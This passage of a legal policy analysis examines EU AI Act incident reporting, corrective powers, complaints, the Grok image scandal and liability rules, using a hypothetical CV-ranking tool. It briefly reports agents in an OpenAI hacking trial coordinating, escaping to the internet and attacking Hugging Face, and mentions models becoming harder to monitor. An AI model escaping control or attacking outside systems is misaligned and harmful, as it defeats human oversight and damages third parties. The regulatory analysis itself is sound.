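| Any other serious incident | 15 days |

A widespread infringement is a breach of EU law that harms the collective interests of people in several countries, for example when one company follows the same unlawful practice in at least three of them at once. A provider that needs more time may send an incomplete report first. Failing to report can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025).

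If another EU law already imposes equivalent reporting duties, as for power grids and banks, Article 73 requires providers to report only breaches of fundamental rights (Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* has more detail). The same limit applies to medical devices.

### Indirect causes

The Commission published draft guidance on these rules in September 2025 and took comments until November. Latham & Watkins expected the final version to apply from August 2026, but it seems not to have appeared by early December. The *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) is therefore still the most detailed official interpretation, although some of its examples are blank placeholders.

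Under the draft, an AI system causes a harm if the harm would not have happened, or probably would not have happened, without the system's error, even if a human decision came in between. If a system misreads a scan and a patient is harmed because a doctor relied on the result, the provider must report the harm. The Commission gives a similar example from recruitment, in which a system discards highly qualified candidates because of their gender or ethnicity and the employer considers only those who remain. The provider must therefore report the harm even though a recruiter made the final choice.

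This test works better for harm to one patient than for a statistical pattern. The gap keeps 240 minority applicants a year off shortlists. The employers reject 5,040 minority applicants a year, and nobody can tell which 240 of them the tool harmed. The chance that it harmed any one of them is about 5%, which is far below "probably". The Commission should make clear in the final version that evidence about the group is enough.

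The draft also excludes incidents that result from wrong or unexpected use, or from unexpected errors by users. A recruiter's over-reliance on the ranking should not be excluded, because Article 14 mentions automation bias and a provider can hardly call it unexpected. Repurposing is more likely to be excluded. If an employer uses the tool in a way nobody foresaw, the provider need not report the harm, even though an authority would be least able to predict this kind of case on its own.

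### One biased shortlist

An employer in Utrecht uses the CV-ranking tool to fill a vacancy. Three of its 30 applicants belong to the minority. One is highly qualified, but the tool does not recognise her foreign degree, and she misses the shortlist.

This may already breach equality law, and Article 3(49) does not require that a breach of fundamental rights be serious. The Commission adds that condition in its draft, reasoning that Article 73 concerns serious incidents as a whole and that authorities would otherwise receive many reports that call for no action. Under the draft, only breaches that significantly interfere with fundamental rights "on a large scale" should be reportable, so the company probably does not have to report the Utrecht shortlist.

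The filter is sensible for an authority with a small staff, but it also discards individual cases that could add up to a pattern, as when forty employers might each notice one strange shortlist. EU medical device law deals with this through trend reporting, which requires manufacturers to report a statistically significant increase in minor incidents. The AI Act has no equivalent, but the company can still ask its customers to report odd rankings and count them itself.

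The draft places heavy demands on employers that identify a serious incident. They must inform the provider within 24 hours, then the distributor or importer and the authorities. If the provider does not answer within another 24 hours, its duties pass to the employer. A small hotel that noticed a problem on Friday evening could by Sunday be responsible for investigating someone else's software.

### A pattern in the pooled data

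The gap of four percentage points across all 200 employers is easier to call large-scale. However, the Commission's draft never defines awareness, which makes it harder to say when the company became aware of the gap. Under EU guidance for medical devices, the reporting period starts when the first employee receives information, such as a complaint, about a potentially reportable incident. The Commission drew on that guidance for its examples of serious harm to health but did not adopt this rule.

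Unlike a complaint, which arrives on a particular day, a statistical finding can take months to become clear. Suppose the company's analysts find the gap on 1 April. On 1 June its lawyers conclude that the demand for fluent written Dutch, which explains most of the gap, cannot be justified for warehouse jobs. The report is due by 16 April if the company counts as aware once its analysts find the gap, or by 16 June if it must first know that the gap is unlawful. If the same practice affects applicants in three countries, it might count as a widespread infringement, with a deadline of 3 April.

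A cautious company would send an incomplete report in April, but a less cautious one could avoid having to report by never comparing the groups, because it would never become aware of a gap. This would probably breach its monitoring duty under Article 72, but an authority would have to discover and prove that separately.

After reporting, the company must investigate the incident, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must tell the authority before changing the tool in any way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The Commission's examples of such changes include overwriting training data and changing log files. The company should therefore save a copy of the model, its settings and its logs before retraining. It should also ask the authority which sensitive data to keep, because Article 4a otherwise requires it to delete those data once it has corrected the bias.

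### Harms the definition misses

Here is how the definition, as the Commission reads it in the draft, would probably apply to some other events involving the tool:

| Event | Reportable? |
|---|---|
| The tool discards every applicant with a foreign name | Yes |
| The same people fail at every employer they apply to | Only if this breaches equality law or another law protecting fundamental rights |
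| Older people stop applying because they expect a machine to reject them | Probably not |
| An employer uses the tool for dismissals against the instructions | Only if the provider could have foreseen it |
| The company finds a serious bias before any customer installs the new version | No, because nobody has suffered harm |

Rejection by every employer is serious for the person, but it is not in itself unlawful, and a lost job is not damage to property. The definition of a serious incident works best for harms that the law already recognises and that someone can connect to an event. If a harm consists of many small losses, it is possible that none of them will qualify, however large the total.

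The definition also leaves out near misses. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries whose framework the Commission tries to follow, calls an event that could have caused harm an "AI hazard" and reserves "AI incident" for actual harm. A provider that narrowly avoids a disaster may have the most useful information of all, but Article 73 does not require the provider to share it.

Nor does Article 73 apply to systems outside the high-risk tier, such as text-based AI companions, even if a user dies.

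### Incidents involving general-purpose models

According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, Article 55(1)(c) separately requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to track and document serious incidents and possible corrective measures, and to report them to the AI Office without undue delay. The Commission's template for these reports states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

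Article 3(49) defines serious incidents only for AI systems, so the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice supplies the details for providers of models. Its deadlines match those in Article 73, except that companies that sign the Code also promise to report serious cybersecurity breaches within five days.

An incident in July 2026 tested these rules. During an internal OpenAI trial of its models' hacking abilities, about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate with one another and escape to the open internet. According to *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), some 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. OpenAI then told the public and the AI Office.

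Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that OpenAI had to report this incident but that providers might not have to report future ones. If the agents had escaped and then done nothing, there would have been no victim and OpenAI might have had no duty to report, even though the loss of control would have been the same.

### What reports on medical devices show

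Article 73 has produced no published reports. The closest experience comes from the United States, where makers of medical devices have reported problems to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for decades. They must report deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that would be likely to cause either if they happened again. The American rule therefore covers near misses that Article 73 leaves out.

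In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) found 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 in the FDA's database for 823 devices that use AI, or little more than one per device. About 91% concerned malfunctions, 9% injuries and 0.2% deaths.

Two products, a laboratory system that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor, accounted for 594 of the reports, or 63%. Babic and colleagues also write that fewer than five devices accounted for more than 98%, compared with about 85% for devices without AI. The 98% figure is hard to reconcile with their table, in which the four largest product categories make up 82%. The reports are heavily concentrated in either case, but the products with the most reports are not necessarily the most dangerous, because their makers may be more conscientious about reporting.

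Many reports lacked basic facts, more often than reports on medical devices in general:

| Missing information | AI devices | Medical devices in general |
|---|---|---|
| Place of the event | 100% | 90% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 22% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 13% |

Late reports are a wider problem. Almost 30% of American device reports were late or lacked accurate dates, according to Citeline's *Study*, a trade press summary of research led by Alexander Everhart.

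Even complete reports can be misleading. In both of the reported deaths, relatives either said the patient had died of unrelated causes or gave no sign that the glucose monitor was involved. In another case, the manufacturer reported an injury after a heart scan missed a problem, but later traced the error to a human analyst. By contrast, a platform for monitoring patients remotely had only two reports, so it would look almost harmless by count, but both described emergency alerts that never reached the right people.

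The database also doesn't record how often people use each device. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* describes a navigation system for sinus surgery that had eight unconfirmed reports in its first three years or so. After its maker added AI in 2021, the FDA received at least 100. The increase is a reason to investigate, but it could also reflect wider use or more attention from surgeons.

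Babic and colleagues could not count unreported problems, but they give several reasons to expect many. Doctors who find a tool unhelpful may ignore it rather than report it, since unhelpfulness is not normally reportable. It is also hard to tell whether the AI, another part of the device or the user caused an error. And patients or staff may not answer when the manufacturer asks for details.

The reason that matters most for the CV-ranking tool is that some faults can be seen only by comparing many cases, so nobody reports them. Suppose a device tells each of 100 patients that they have an 80% chance of a disease, and only 30 of them have it. The device is badly wrong, but no single case shows this, because any healthy patient could be one of the 20% expected not to have the disease.

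A rejected applicant is less likely than these patients to discover a mistake. A misdiagnosed patient may later become ill and learn of the error, whereas an applicant usually learns nothing more after the rejection. We should therefore expect few reports from individuals about the tool, and a low number would be weak evidence that it is safe.

Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers tell the FDA every quarter if they have significantly changed a device's training data or the conditions in which people use it. Under a similar rule, the company that sells the CV-ranking tool would have to report that it had started selling to Portuguese hotels. An authority could then ask for results from Portugal before anyone had complained.

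### Correcting, withdrawing and recalling

If a provider has reason to think that a high-risk system breaches the Act, Article 20 requires it to correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system immediately, as appropriate, even if no serious incident has occurred. Withdrawing a system means stopping its supply to new customers. Recalling it means taking it back from existing customers or putting it out of use for them.

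Under the same article, a provider that learns that its system presents a risk must immediately investigate the causes, together with any deployer that reported the problem, and inform the authorities. This duty applies even if no harm has occurred yet, and it does not require the large scale that the Commission wants for breaches of fundamental rights. It could therefore cover some cases that Article 73 misses, including the pattern in the pooled data before the lawyers have finished their opinion.

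Stopping online software is technically easy, but an order to stop it may affect more people than it should. Perez recounts that in June 2026 the United States government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. It had restored access by 1 July. The company behind the CV-ranking tool could more easily withdraw it from a single country, because it knows where its customers are. But by then those customers may have no other way to read the applications they receive.

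Perez had two language models classify 1,213 incidents of AI harm and found that the system was not stopped in about 80% of them. This figure is a rough guide because collections of incidents are not random samples. For informational, economic and societal harms, including those from a biased hiring tool, the missing means of stopping the system was mostly legal or institutional, such as somebody with the authority to intervene. For physical harms and AI agents, it was mostly technical.

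### What market surveillance authorities can order

National authorities get their main power from Article 79, which requires them to evaluate whether an AI system complies with the Act if they have sufficient reason to think it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The Act takes its meaning of "risk" from EU market surveillance law. It covers harm beyond what is reasonable and acceptable under normal or foreseeable conditions of use, including how long people use the product. Whether a system presents a risk therefore depends partly on the setting and duration of its use, which play no part in classifying it.

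If the authority finds a breach, it orders the company to correct, withdraw or recall the system within at most 15 working days. A company that corrects its system must do so throughout the EU. If the company does nothing, the authority can restrict or ban the system on its national market. The Commission and the other member states then have three months to object, or 30 days for a banned practice. If nobody objects, the measure counts as justified and the other member states must take suitable measures too.

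An authority that receives a report of a serious incident must take appropriate measures within seven days, which may include a recall. If the incident concerns fundamental rights, the authority must also tell the bodies that protect them. For the CV-ranking tool, these would probably include the national equality body, which has more experience judging whether a gap in selection rates is lawful.

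Article 80 deals with providers that relied on an exception in Article 6(3) for a system that is high-risk. The authority can require such a provider to meet all the high-risk requirements, and fine it if it misclassified the system to avoid them. As drafted, the procedure covers only providers that used an exception, so the authority would have to use its general powers against a provider that claims its system was never on the Annex III list.

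Article 82 matters most for harm arising in use, because it covers high-risk systems that comply with the Act but still present a risk. After consulting the bodies that protect fundamental rights, the authority can require the company to remove the risk. For example, if the CV-ranking tool passed every test but led 200 employers to reject the same people, the authority could in principle order the company to make the tool rank applicants differently for different employers. EU product law has long had a similar rule for goods.

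A provider might fairly object that it cannot plan if following all the rules does not protect it, so authorities should be careful about when they use Article 82. But without the article, an authority that learned of an unforeseen harm could only wait for lawmakers to change the rules. Proving the harm is likely to be the greater obstacle, because the authority would need pooled results that only the provider can readily collect, and perhaps linked records that the provider may not hold.

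The Act's corrective powers seem not to cover two groups of systems. The first is systems that comply with the Act and are not high-risk. If a text-based companion meets its few duties under the Act and still harms its users, the authority can evaluate it under Article 79 but has no breach to correct, and it cannot use Article 82, which covers only high-risk systems. The EU's general product safety rules may help with consumer products, but they focus on health and safety. The second group is older high-risk systems, which Article 111(2) exempts until their design changes. On a literal reading, the exemption covers these corrective powers too.

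### Complaints

Anyone with grounds to believe that someone has breached the AI Act can complain to a market surveillance authority under Article 85. The complainant does not have to be a victim, so a trade union or a researcher could complain about the CV-ranking tool.

However, the authority only has to take the complaint into account in its supervision and handle it under its own procedures. Data protection law goes further by requiring data protection authorities to tell people what happened to their complaints and letting people go to court if they are ignored. Article 85 leaves other remedies intact, including claims for compensation, but it does not entitle a rejected applicant to a decision about the tool.

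A single complaint has the same weakness as a single incident report. An authority could partly overcome this by recording which product each complaint concerns. One complaint against each of 15 employers looks like 15 unrelated disputes until someone notices that all the employers use the same software. If the employers are in different countries, the national authorities would have to share their records to notice the connection.

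### The AI Office's larger role

Under the amended Article 75, the AI Office supervises most systems that companies build on their own general-purpose models, with exceptions such as regulated products, critical infrastructure and the courts. It also supervises AI systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine. Providers of high-risk systems under its supervision report serious incidents to the AI Office, which passes the information to an authority in the provider's country.

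The division could put two similar products under different supervisors. A national authority supervises the CV-ranking tool because the company behind it uses another developer's language model. If that developer sold a competing tool, the AI Office would supervise it.

Under the amended text, the AI Office can inspect premises, order companies to explain their systems and keep data, and bring in outside experts. A company can offer commitments to settle a case, and the AI Office can make them binding. If a company does not comply, the AI Office can impose fines and periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day of delay. The AI Office must publish its decisions on commitments and breaches.

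One central supervisor should notice more easily a harm spread thinly across many countries, but it may also become a bottleneck. If a national authority suspects a breach by a provider in the AI Office's remit, it must ask the AI Office to act and may wait up to four months to hear whether it will. Lawmakers promised the AI Office adequate resources, subject to the annual budget.

### Enforcement so far

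The rules for high-risk systems do not yet apply, so no authority has had to decide whether a CV-ranking tool breaches them. The most visible supervision concerns general-purpose models. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

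These requests for information do not establish that either company broke the law. In an open letter that month, three civil society organisations, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urged EU leaders to go further if necessary, by evaluating the models, fining companies or removing models from the market. They also pointed out that the strictest duties depend largely on what providers declare about themselves, and wanted the EU to be able to verify those declarations.

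### Grok and sexualised images

Lawmakers had already had to respond to a harm that spread as people used an AI system. Around the turn of 2026, users of the social network X began asking its built-in chatbot, Grok, to undress women in photographs. Grok often did so and posted the results publicly. The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok* reports at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated three million images of women and children within days, according to a news report carried by LexisNexis.

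The estimates differ partly because they count different people. By either estimate, the scale depended on Grok being available within X. Other programs could already make such images, but on X a user needed only to post a short request under someone's photograph, and the result reached an audience at once. A tester could have discovered that Grok would undress people in photographs, but not that so many users would ask it to.

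The AI Act had no specific ban on such systems at the time. The Commission instead opened an investigation on 26 January 2026 under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). That law requires the largest platforms to assess the risks of important new functions before introducing them, and a Commission official said X did not appear to have done so for Grok. The Commission said the risks "seem to have materialised" (Law Society of Ireland, *X faces probe over Grok roll-out in EU*, 2026). Grok's developer, xAI, added safeguards, and Malaysia and the Philippines lifted the blocks they had imposed. The Commission official welcomed the changes but did not think they solved every problem.

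Lawmakers then added two prohibitions to Article 5 that took effect on 2 December 2026, about ten months after the investigation began. They cover child sexual abuse material and realistic images, videos or audio that show an identifiable person's intimate parts, or show the person in sexually explicit activity, without explicit consent. Companies that breach them can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

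Many of the Grok images put women in bikinis or transparent clothing. According to the recitals, the first ban does not cover realistic pictures of partly nude people if the pictures reveal no intimate parts and show no sexually explicit activity. Some of the images that caused the scandal would therefore still be lawful under Article 5, though they may breach other laws on privacy or harassment.

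### The test in Article 5(1a)

A system made for producing such images is simply banned. The harder cases are general image generators and chatbots, which have many lawful uses. Under Article 5(1a), a provider may not supply one of these if both of the following are true:

- The system's design, training, capabilities or user functions make the prohibited images a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome, without significant technical modification.
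- The system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to reliably prevent that outcome, allowing for foreseeable misuse, and to correct misuse that the provider observes or that others report.

The requirement that the result be "reproducible" protects a provider from a ban over one freak result. An authority can check reproducibility by repeating ordinary requests and counting how often the system complies. The condition about technical modification protects the maker of an open model if someone with specialist knowledge rebuilds it to make such images. It doesn't protect a provider whose filter fails when a user rephrases the request, because the recitals expressly cover foreseeable ways around the safeguards.

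The recitals list possible safeguards, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering requests and images, and detecting abuse. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) also mentions safe prompt design. Providers can choose among these safeguards, but the measures they choose must match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the images or make them sufficiently unlikely.

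Lawmakers set no numerical threshold for "sufficiently", and a low failure rate can still cause harm when many people use a system. Suppose an image generator refuses 99% of requests to undress someone. With 1,000 such requests a month, it produces ten images, but with three million it produces 30,000. Because Article 5(1a) requires safeguards to be adequate in light of foreseeable misuse, a provider with a huge audience should have to achieve a lower failure rate than one with a small audience.

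Evidence from use counts in the test because providers have a duty to correct misuse. A provider might release a product with good filters and later learn that users have found a way around them. If it has no means of dealing with such reports, it should fail the test, however good the filters were at first. The recitals treat correction as a separate task from prevention, and one safeguard would be of little use to victims without the other. Both points support requiring both safeguards, although a provider could argue that the wording bans only systems that have neither.

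The timing is less clear. Article 5 prohibits "placing on the market" and "putting into service", which normally refer to the first time a provider supplies a system. If the March release was lawful, it is not obvious that ignoring complaints in May makes it unlawful. The more sensible reading is that a provider running a system online must keep its safeguards adequate while it offers the service. For a model that people have already downloaded, the recitals require only corrective measures that are reasonable given how the provider released it.

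People and organisations that use a system break the ban only if they use it for the purpose of making such material. An advertising agency may therefore use an image generator with poor safeguards for lawful work, and it does not break the ban if the generator accidentally produces a nude image. The generator's provider may still be breaking the law by supplying it.

Reports of misuse will usually come from victims, users and journalists. An ordinary image generator is not high-risk, so the AI Act does not require its provider to pass these reports to an authority under Article 73, however many it receives and even if it has to correct the system. Victims can complain to the authority themselves under Article 85 if they know which program made the picture.

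The Commission is consulting on draft guidelines for the new ban until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026). It could use the guidelines to explain how low a failure rate must be and how quickly a provider must respond to reports. Response time matters because a fix that arrives a month later would do little for a victim whose picture is already circulating.

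## Choosing between control before release and control after harm

The AI Act requires the company behind the CV-ranking tool to test, document and assess it before the first sale. Lawmakers could instead have let the company sell the tool without these steps and made it pay whenever the tool harmed someone.

Economists have compared these approaches for decades, mostly with factories and vehicles in mind. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) identified four considerations for choosing between them: who knows most about the risk, whether the party causing harm can pay for it, whether anyone will sue, and what each system costs to run.

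If a company understands its risks better than a regulator does, there is a good case for letting it choose its own precautions and pay damages for its mistakes. But the prospect of damages influences a company only if it has enough money to pay them and expects to be sued. Sarel (2023), in *Restraining ChatGPT*, sets out the usual reasons why victims don't sue. The harm may be spread across so many people that no victim finds a case worthwhile, it may take so long to appear that the evidence is gone, or nobody may be able to tell who caused it.

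Liability is usually cheaper to run than regulation, because courts deal only with cases of harm, while a regulator also has to supervise companies that never hurt anyone. Shavell (2012) points out that courts can therefore examine each case in more detail.

Sarel applied the four points to ChatGPT and found that three tend to favour liability. The exception was the chance of escaping a lawsuit. In Sarel's example, a lawyer copies a wrong answer from ChatGPT into a court brief and the client loses money. The client has no contract with OpenAI, and the lawyer is the direct cause of the loss, so OpenAI may escape a lawsuit.

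### Three harms compared

The choice between control before release and control after harm depends more on the harm than on the technology. Three invented cases illustrate this. A surgical robot cuts an artery. A CV-ranking tool rejects a qualified applicant because of her ethnic origin. A popular AI assistant steers ten million people towards slightly worse insurance, leaving each of them €2 a year worse off.

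| | Surgical injury | Discriminatory rejection | €2 loss for ten million people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who knows the risk? | The manufacturer, and partly the hospital | The provider, if it pools employers' results | The provider, if it runs a comparison |
| Can the company pay? | Usually, if it has insurance | Usually | Perhaps not the full €20 million |
| Will anyone sue? | Often | Seldom | No, unless victims can sue as a group |
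| Which is cheaper to run? | Liability, if injuries are rare | Unclear, because each case needs statistics | Regulation |

Insurance may become harder to get. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) mention in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* that major insurers have been trying to exclude AI from corporate policies. A small robot maker without cover could go bankrupt after a single month of large claims, leaving some of the damage uncompensated.

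Before release, neither the company nor the regulator knows how large the harm that appears only in use will be. The company can normally find out first, but if it expects to pay for whatever harm it finds, it has a reason not to look. Liability therefore works poorly for this kind of harm unless the law also requires monitoring.

### When to use both

Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, expressed the choice mathematically. A company spends *x* on precautions, and an accident that does *h* worth of harm happens with probability *p*(*x*), which falls as *x* rises. The best spending for society minimises

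*x* + *p*(*x*)*h*.

A company that worries only about lawsuits instead minimises

*x* + *p*(*x*) × *q* × min(*h*, *y*),

where *q* is the probability that a victim sues and *y* is what the company owns. If every victim sues and the company can always pay, the two expressions are the same. Otherwise the company spends too little.

The CV-ranking tool keeps 240 minority applicants a year off shortlists. Suppose each loses €5,000 as a result, or €1.2 million in total, and that the company could prevent this for €100,000 a year. The repair is plainly worth making. But if only one victim in 100 sues and wins, the company expects to pay €12,000 and has no financial reason to make it. About one victim in 12 would have to sue successfully before the repair paid for itself. (These figures are invented too.)

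Regulation has a different weakness in Shavell's model. The regulator cannot see how dangerous each company is, so it sets one standard to suit the average. Safe companies then spend too much on precautions and dangerous ones too little.

Using both regulation and liability usually gives the best result. The regulator can set a lower standard than it would alone, because the threat of lawsuits pushes the more dangerous companies to exceed it. But if lawsuits are too unlikely or companies too poor, liability adds nothing. On this reasoning, both should apply to the surgical robot, but only regulation to the €2 loss. Discriminatory rejection is closer to the €2 loss, unless the law makes it easier to sue.

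Pollution also tends to act slowly, has many victims and comes from many sources. In *Tort Law as an Environmental Policy Instrument*, Abelkop (2014) similarly concludes that lawsuits seldom control it well on their own but can fill gaps that regulators leave. American law, for instance, has one statute on handling toxic waste and another that makes those responsible for contamination pay.

Sarel is more cautious about combining control before release with control after harm. A regulator may relax because it expects the courts to deter companies. If complying with the rules protects a company from lawsuits, the company will do only the minimum, even if it could cheaply do better. The cost of possible lawsuits may also raise prices or drive small companies out of the market.

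### The arguments for each approach

The best argument for control before release is that some harms cannot be undone. Damages cannot bring back a dead patient or give back the year an applicant spent being turned down by every employer. In 2019 the Commission's expert group recommended a precautionary approach to AI that threatens substantial harm. According to Smuha and Yeung, the Commission left this recommendation out of its 2020 White Paper, although the Act later banned some practices.

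The strength of this argument depends on whether we learn anything by waiting. Guerreiro and colleagues contrast two earlier economic models. In Acemoglu and Lensman's, society learns about the danger as time passes, which favors delay. In Gans's, society learns by using AI, which can justify spreading it faster as long as the decision is reversible. Harm arising in use is closer to Gans's case, because we can't learn how recruiters use a tool until they have it. But a company can withdraw the software much more easily than it can reverse a year of hiring decisions.

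Guerreiro and colleagues propose a compromise in which the regulator either permits full release or requires a limited trial first. After a trial, the regulator uses the results to decide whether the company may expand the release or must withdraw the system. In their model, the probability that a trial produces useful information is (*μ*/*κ*)^α, where *μ* is the number of users in the trial and *κ* is the number that would make the information certain. To use invented values, if *κ* is all 200 employers and α is 0.5, a trial with ten employers has a 22% chance of producing useful information, and one with 50 has a 50% chance. For a harm that comes from everyone using the same tool, *κ* may well be close to the whole market.

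Companies sometimes limit a release voluntarily, as Anthropic did with its Claude Mythos model in April 2026. The AI Act permits sandboxes and trials, but it does not require a provider to return to an authority for a second decision before a wider release.

Supporters of lighter checks before release prefer to rely on liability after the sale. Weil (2025), in *The case for AI liability*, argues that advance rules require lawmakers to agree on how dangerous AI is, whereas liability lets them disagree and adjusts to the harm that occurs. A company has little reason to improve further once it has passed an approval test, but paying for every injury gives it a continuing reason. Liability also helps people who are not customers, such as job applicants rejected by a CV-ranking tool, who cannot punish its maker by buying another one.

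Weil favours strict liability, under which a company pays even if it was careful. When a driver in an SUV hits a pedestrian, courts normally ask whether the driver was speeding or drunk, not whether the trip was worth the risk or a lighter car would have been safer. Weil expects courts to be just as narrow with AI, checking whether a developer followed usual practice but not whether it should have built the system at all.

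Guerreiro and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion about disagreement. In their model, developers are more optimistic than the rest of society, and a charge based on harm fails because a developer that expects no harm also expects no charge. Both arguments can be right, because lawmakers can impose liability without agreeing on the danger, but an overconfident company may still ignore that liability until the first judgment. The United States has relied heavily on liability after harm. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, described US preventive regulation of the most advanced AI as "anemic", which left much of the oversight to the courts.

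Ebers criticises the Act's fixed lists and wants duties to depend on each system's actual risks and benefits. Regulation can also cause harm, since a hospital that avoids an AI scanner because of the paperwork may miss tumours. EU law on medical devices accepts a risk if the benefits outweigh it, so a manufacturer can defend an opaque system by showing that it is more accurate than a transparent one. It is unclear whether the AI Act allows the same defence.

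This argument is persuasive for a scanner, because the same patient takes the risk and gets the benefit. It is less persuasive for the CV-ranking tool, which saves the employer money while the rejected applicant bears the harm. Weighing the employer's savings against the applicant's harm in a single total could justify approving a tool that treats a minority badly.

Smuha and Yeung start from that applicant, and object that the Commission's 2021 proposal gave no rights to the people AI systems affect. The final Act includes a right to complain and a limited right to an explanation. On Smuha and Yeung's approach, the applicant can demand equal treatment whatever the average risk. Ebers partly agrees, because a right is either breached or not, and thinking in terms of risk tends to overlook individuals. In practice, though, an applicant depends on someone else's monitoring to learn that she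 has a claim.

*Conformity Assessments and Post-market Monitoring* (Mökander et al., 2022) treats assessment before release and monitoring afterwards as parts of one auditing system. The paper concerned the draft Act, but the idea still makes sense. The assessment records how the CV-ranking tool performed at the start. Monitoring needs that record as a baseline to show whether the tool still performs that way, and without monitoring the certificate gradually goes out of date.

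### The two liability directives

In September 2022 the Commission proposed two directives to make it easier to get compensation for harm from AI. Only one became law.

Directive (EU) 2024/2853 replaces the EU's 1985 rules on defective products and applies to products marketed after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software as a product, including AI systems that run online, but exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Claimants must prove that the product was defective and caused their damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

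The directive covers:

- death and personal injury, including medically recognised harm to psychological health
- damage to property, unless the owner uses it only for professional purposes
- destruction or corruption of data that the owner does not use for professional purposes

Several of its rules suit harm that arises in use. Courts must consider how people could be expected to use the product and whether it can learn after release. A manufacturer that keeps control of its software remains responsible for defects caused by updates, or by the lack of an update needed for safety.

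Under the new directive, a court must also presume that a product is defective if it breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the damage in question, though the manufacturer can try to rebut this. Complying with the AI Act does not in itself protect a manufacturer from liability, which avoids much of the problem Sarel describes.

A manufacturer is not liable if scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect while the product was under its control, though member states may restrict this defence. A provider could therefore argue that nobody could have known about a harm that appeared only after two years of use. This argument is weaker if the provider still controls the software once evidence of the harm exists.

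The directive clearly covers the surgical injury. It might also cover psychological injury that an AI companion causes a teenager, even though companions are not on the Act's high-risk list. Liability would then apply more widely than the Act's main duties.

A discriminatory rejection is different, because losing the chance of a job is neither an injury nor damage to property or data. Recital 24 confirms that discrimination, breaches of privacy and purely financial losses do not by themselves lead to liability under the directive. The €2 loss is excluded for the same reason. An applicant who developed diagnosed depression could claim for that, but would have to show that a defect in the tool caused it. One argument for the limit is that a software company that had to pay for every financial loss, even when it had not been careless, could hardly estimate or insure the cost. But the limit leaves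 the provider of a recruitment tool with little risk of liability under this directive.

The other proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have applied to claims based on fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and presume, in some circumstances, that a proven fault caused the AI system's output. When the Commission presented the proposal, it gave discrimination in recruitment as an example of a claim the directive would make easier. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

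Wachter (2024), in *Limitations and Loopholes in the EU AI Act and AI Liability Directives*, criticised both directives for concentrating on material harm and neglecting bias and harm to society. That criticism is fair for the revised Product Liability Directive, which passed, but less fair for the withdrawn AI Liability Directive, which would have let national law determine which kinds of damage count. Claimants under the withdrawn directive would still have had to prove that someone was at fault.

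The loss of a liability rule may matter because, in Burnat and Davidson's model, penalties tied directly to the outcome keep working even when a vendor controls the evidence that inspectors need. However, these penalties work only if somebody first notices the outcome.

### Other ways to get compensation

A rejected applicant's best claim is usually against the employer under equality law. If she can establish facts that suggest discrimination, the employer must prove that there was none, but those facts are hard to get. Galina Meister, a Russian-born engineer, applied twice for a job at a German software company and was not interviewed. In 2012 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that she had no right to know whether the company had hired someone else, or on what criteria. But the court added that a refusal to give any information could count as one of the facts suggesting discrimination.

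Data protection law is useful because it covers non-material damage such as distress. The Court ruled in 2023 that the damage does not have to reach a minimum level of seriousness, but the claimant must prove that it exists and results from a breach. It also held that year that a company producing a credit score may itself be making an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. By analogy, the provider of the CV-ranking tool could be responsible for its rankings if employers simply follow them.

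For small losses, the most useful law may be Directive (EU) 2020/1828, which lets approved organisations sue on behalf of many consumers. The AI Act is one of the laws it covers. A consumer who loses €2 is unlikely to sue, but a consumer organisation might if the losses total €20 million. Jobseekers probably do not count as consumers, so they would need a trade union, an equality body or a national law on group claims.

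An employer that loses a discrimination case may try to recover its losses from the provider under their contract. This could put useful pressure on the provider, but only if applicants win cases and the contract does not exclude such claims.

### What medicines show

Medicines have long been subject to both kinds of control. A manufacturer must normally test a new medicine on people in controlled trials before selling it, which is far more than the AI Act requires for the CV-ranking tool. After the medicine goes on sale, regulators keep watching for harm, and patients can sue.

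In *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics Approved by the US Food and Drug Administration Between 2001 and 2010* (2017), Nicholas Downing and colleagues followed 222 new medicines for a median of almost 12 years to measure how often serious safety problems emerged despite review before approval. They found such problems with 71 of the medicines, or 32%. The 123 safety events comprised three withdrawals, 61 of the regulator's most prominent warnings and 59 other safety announcements. For half of the affected medicines, the first event came more than 4.2 years after approval.

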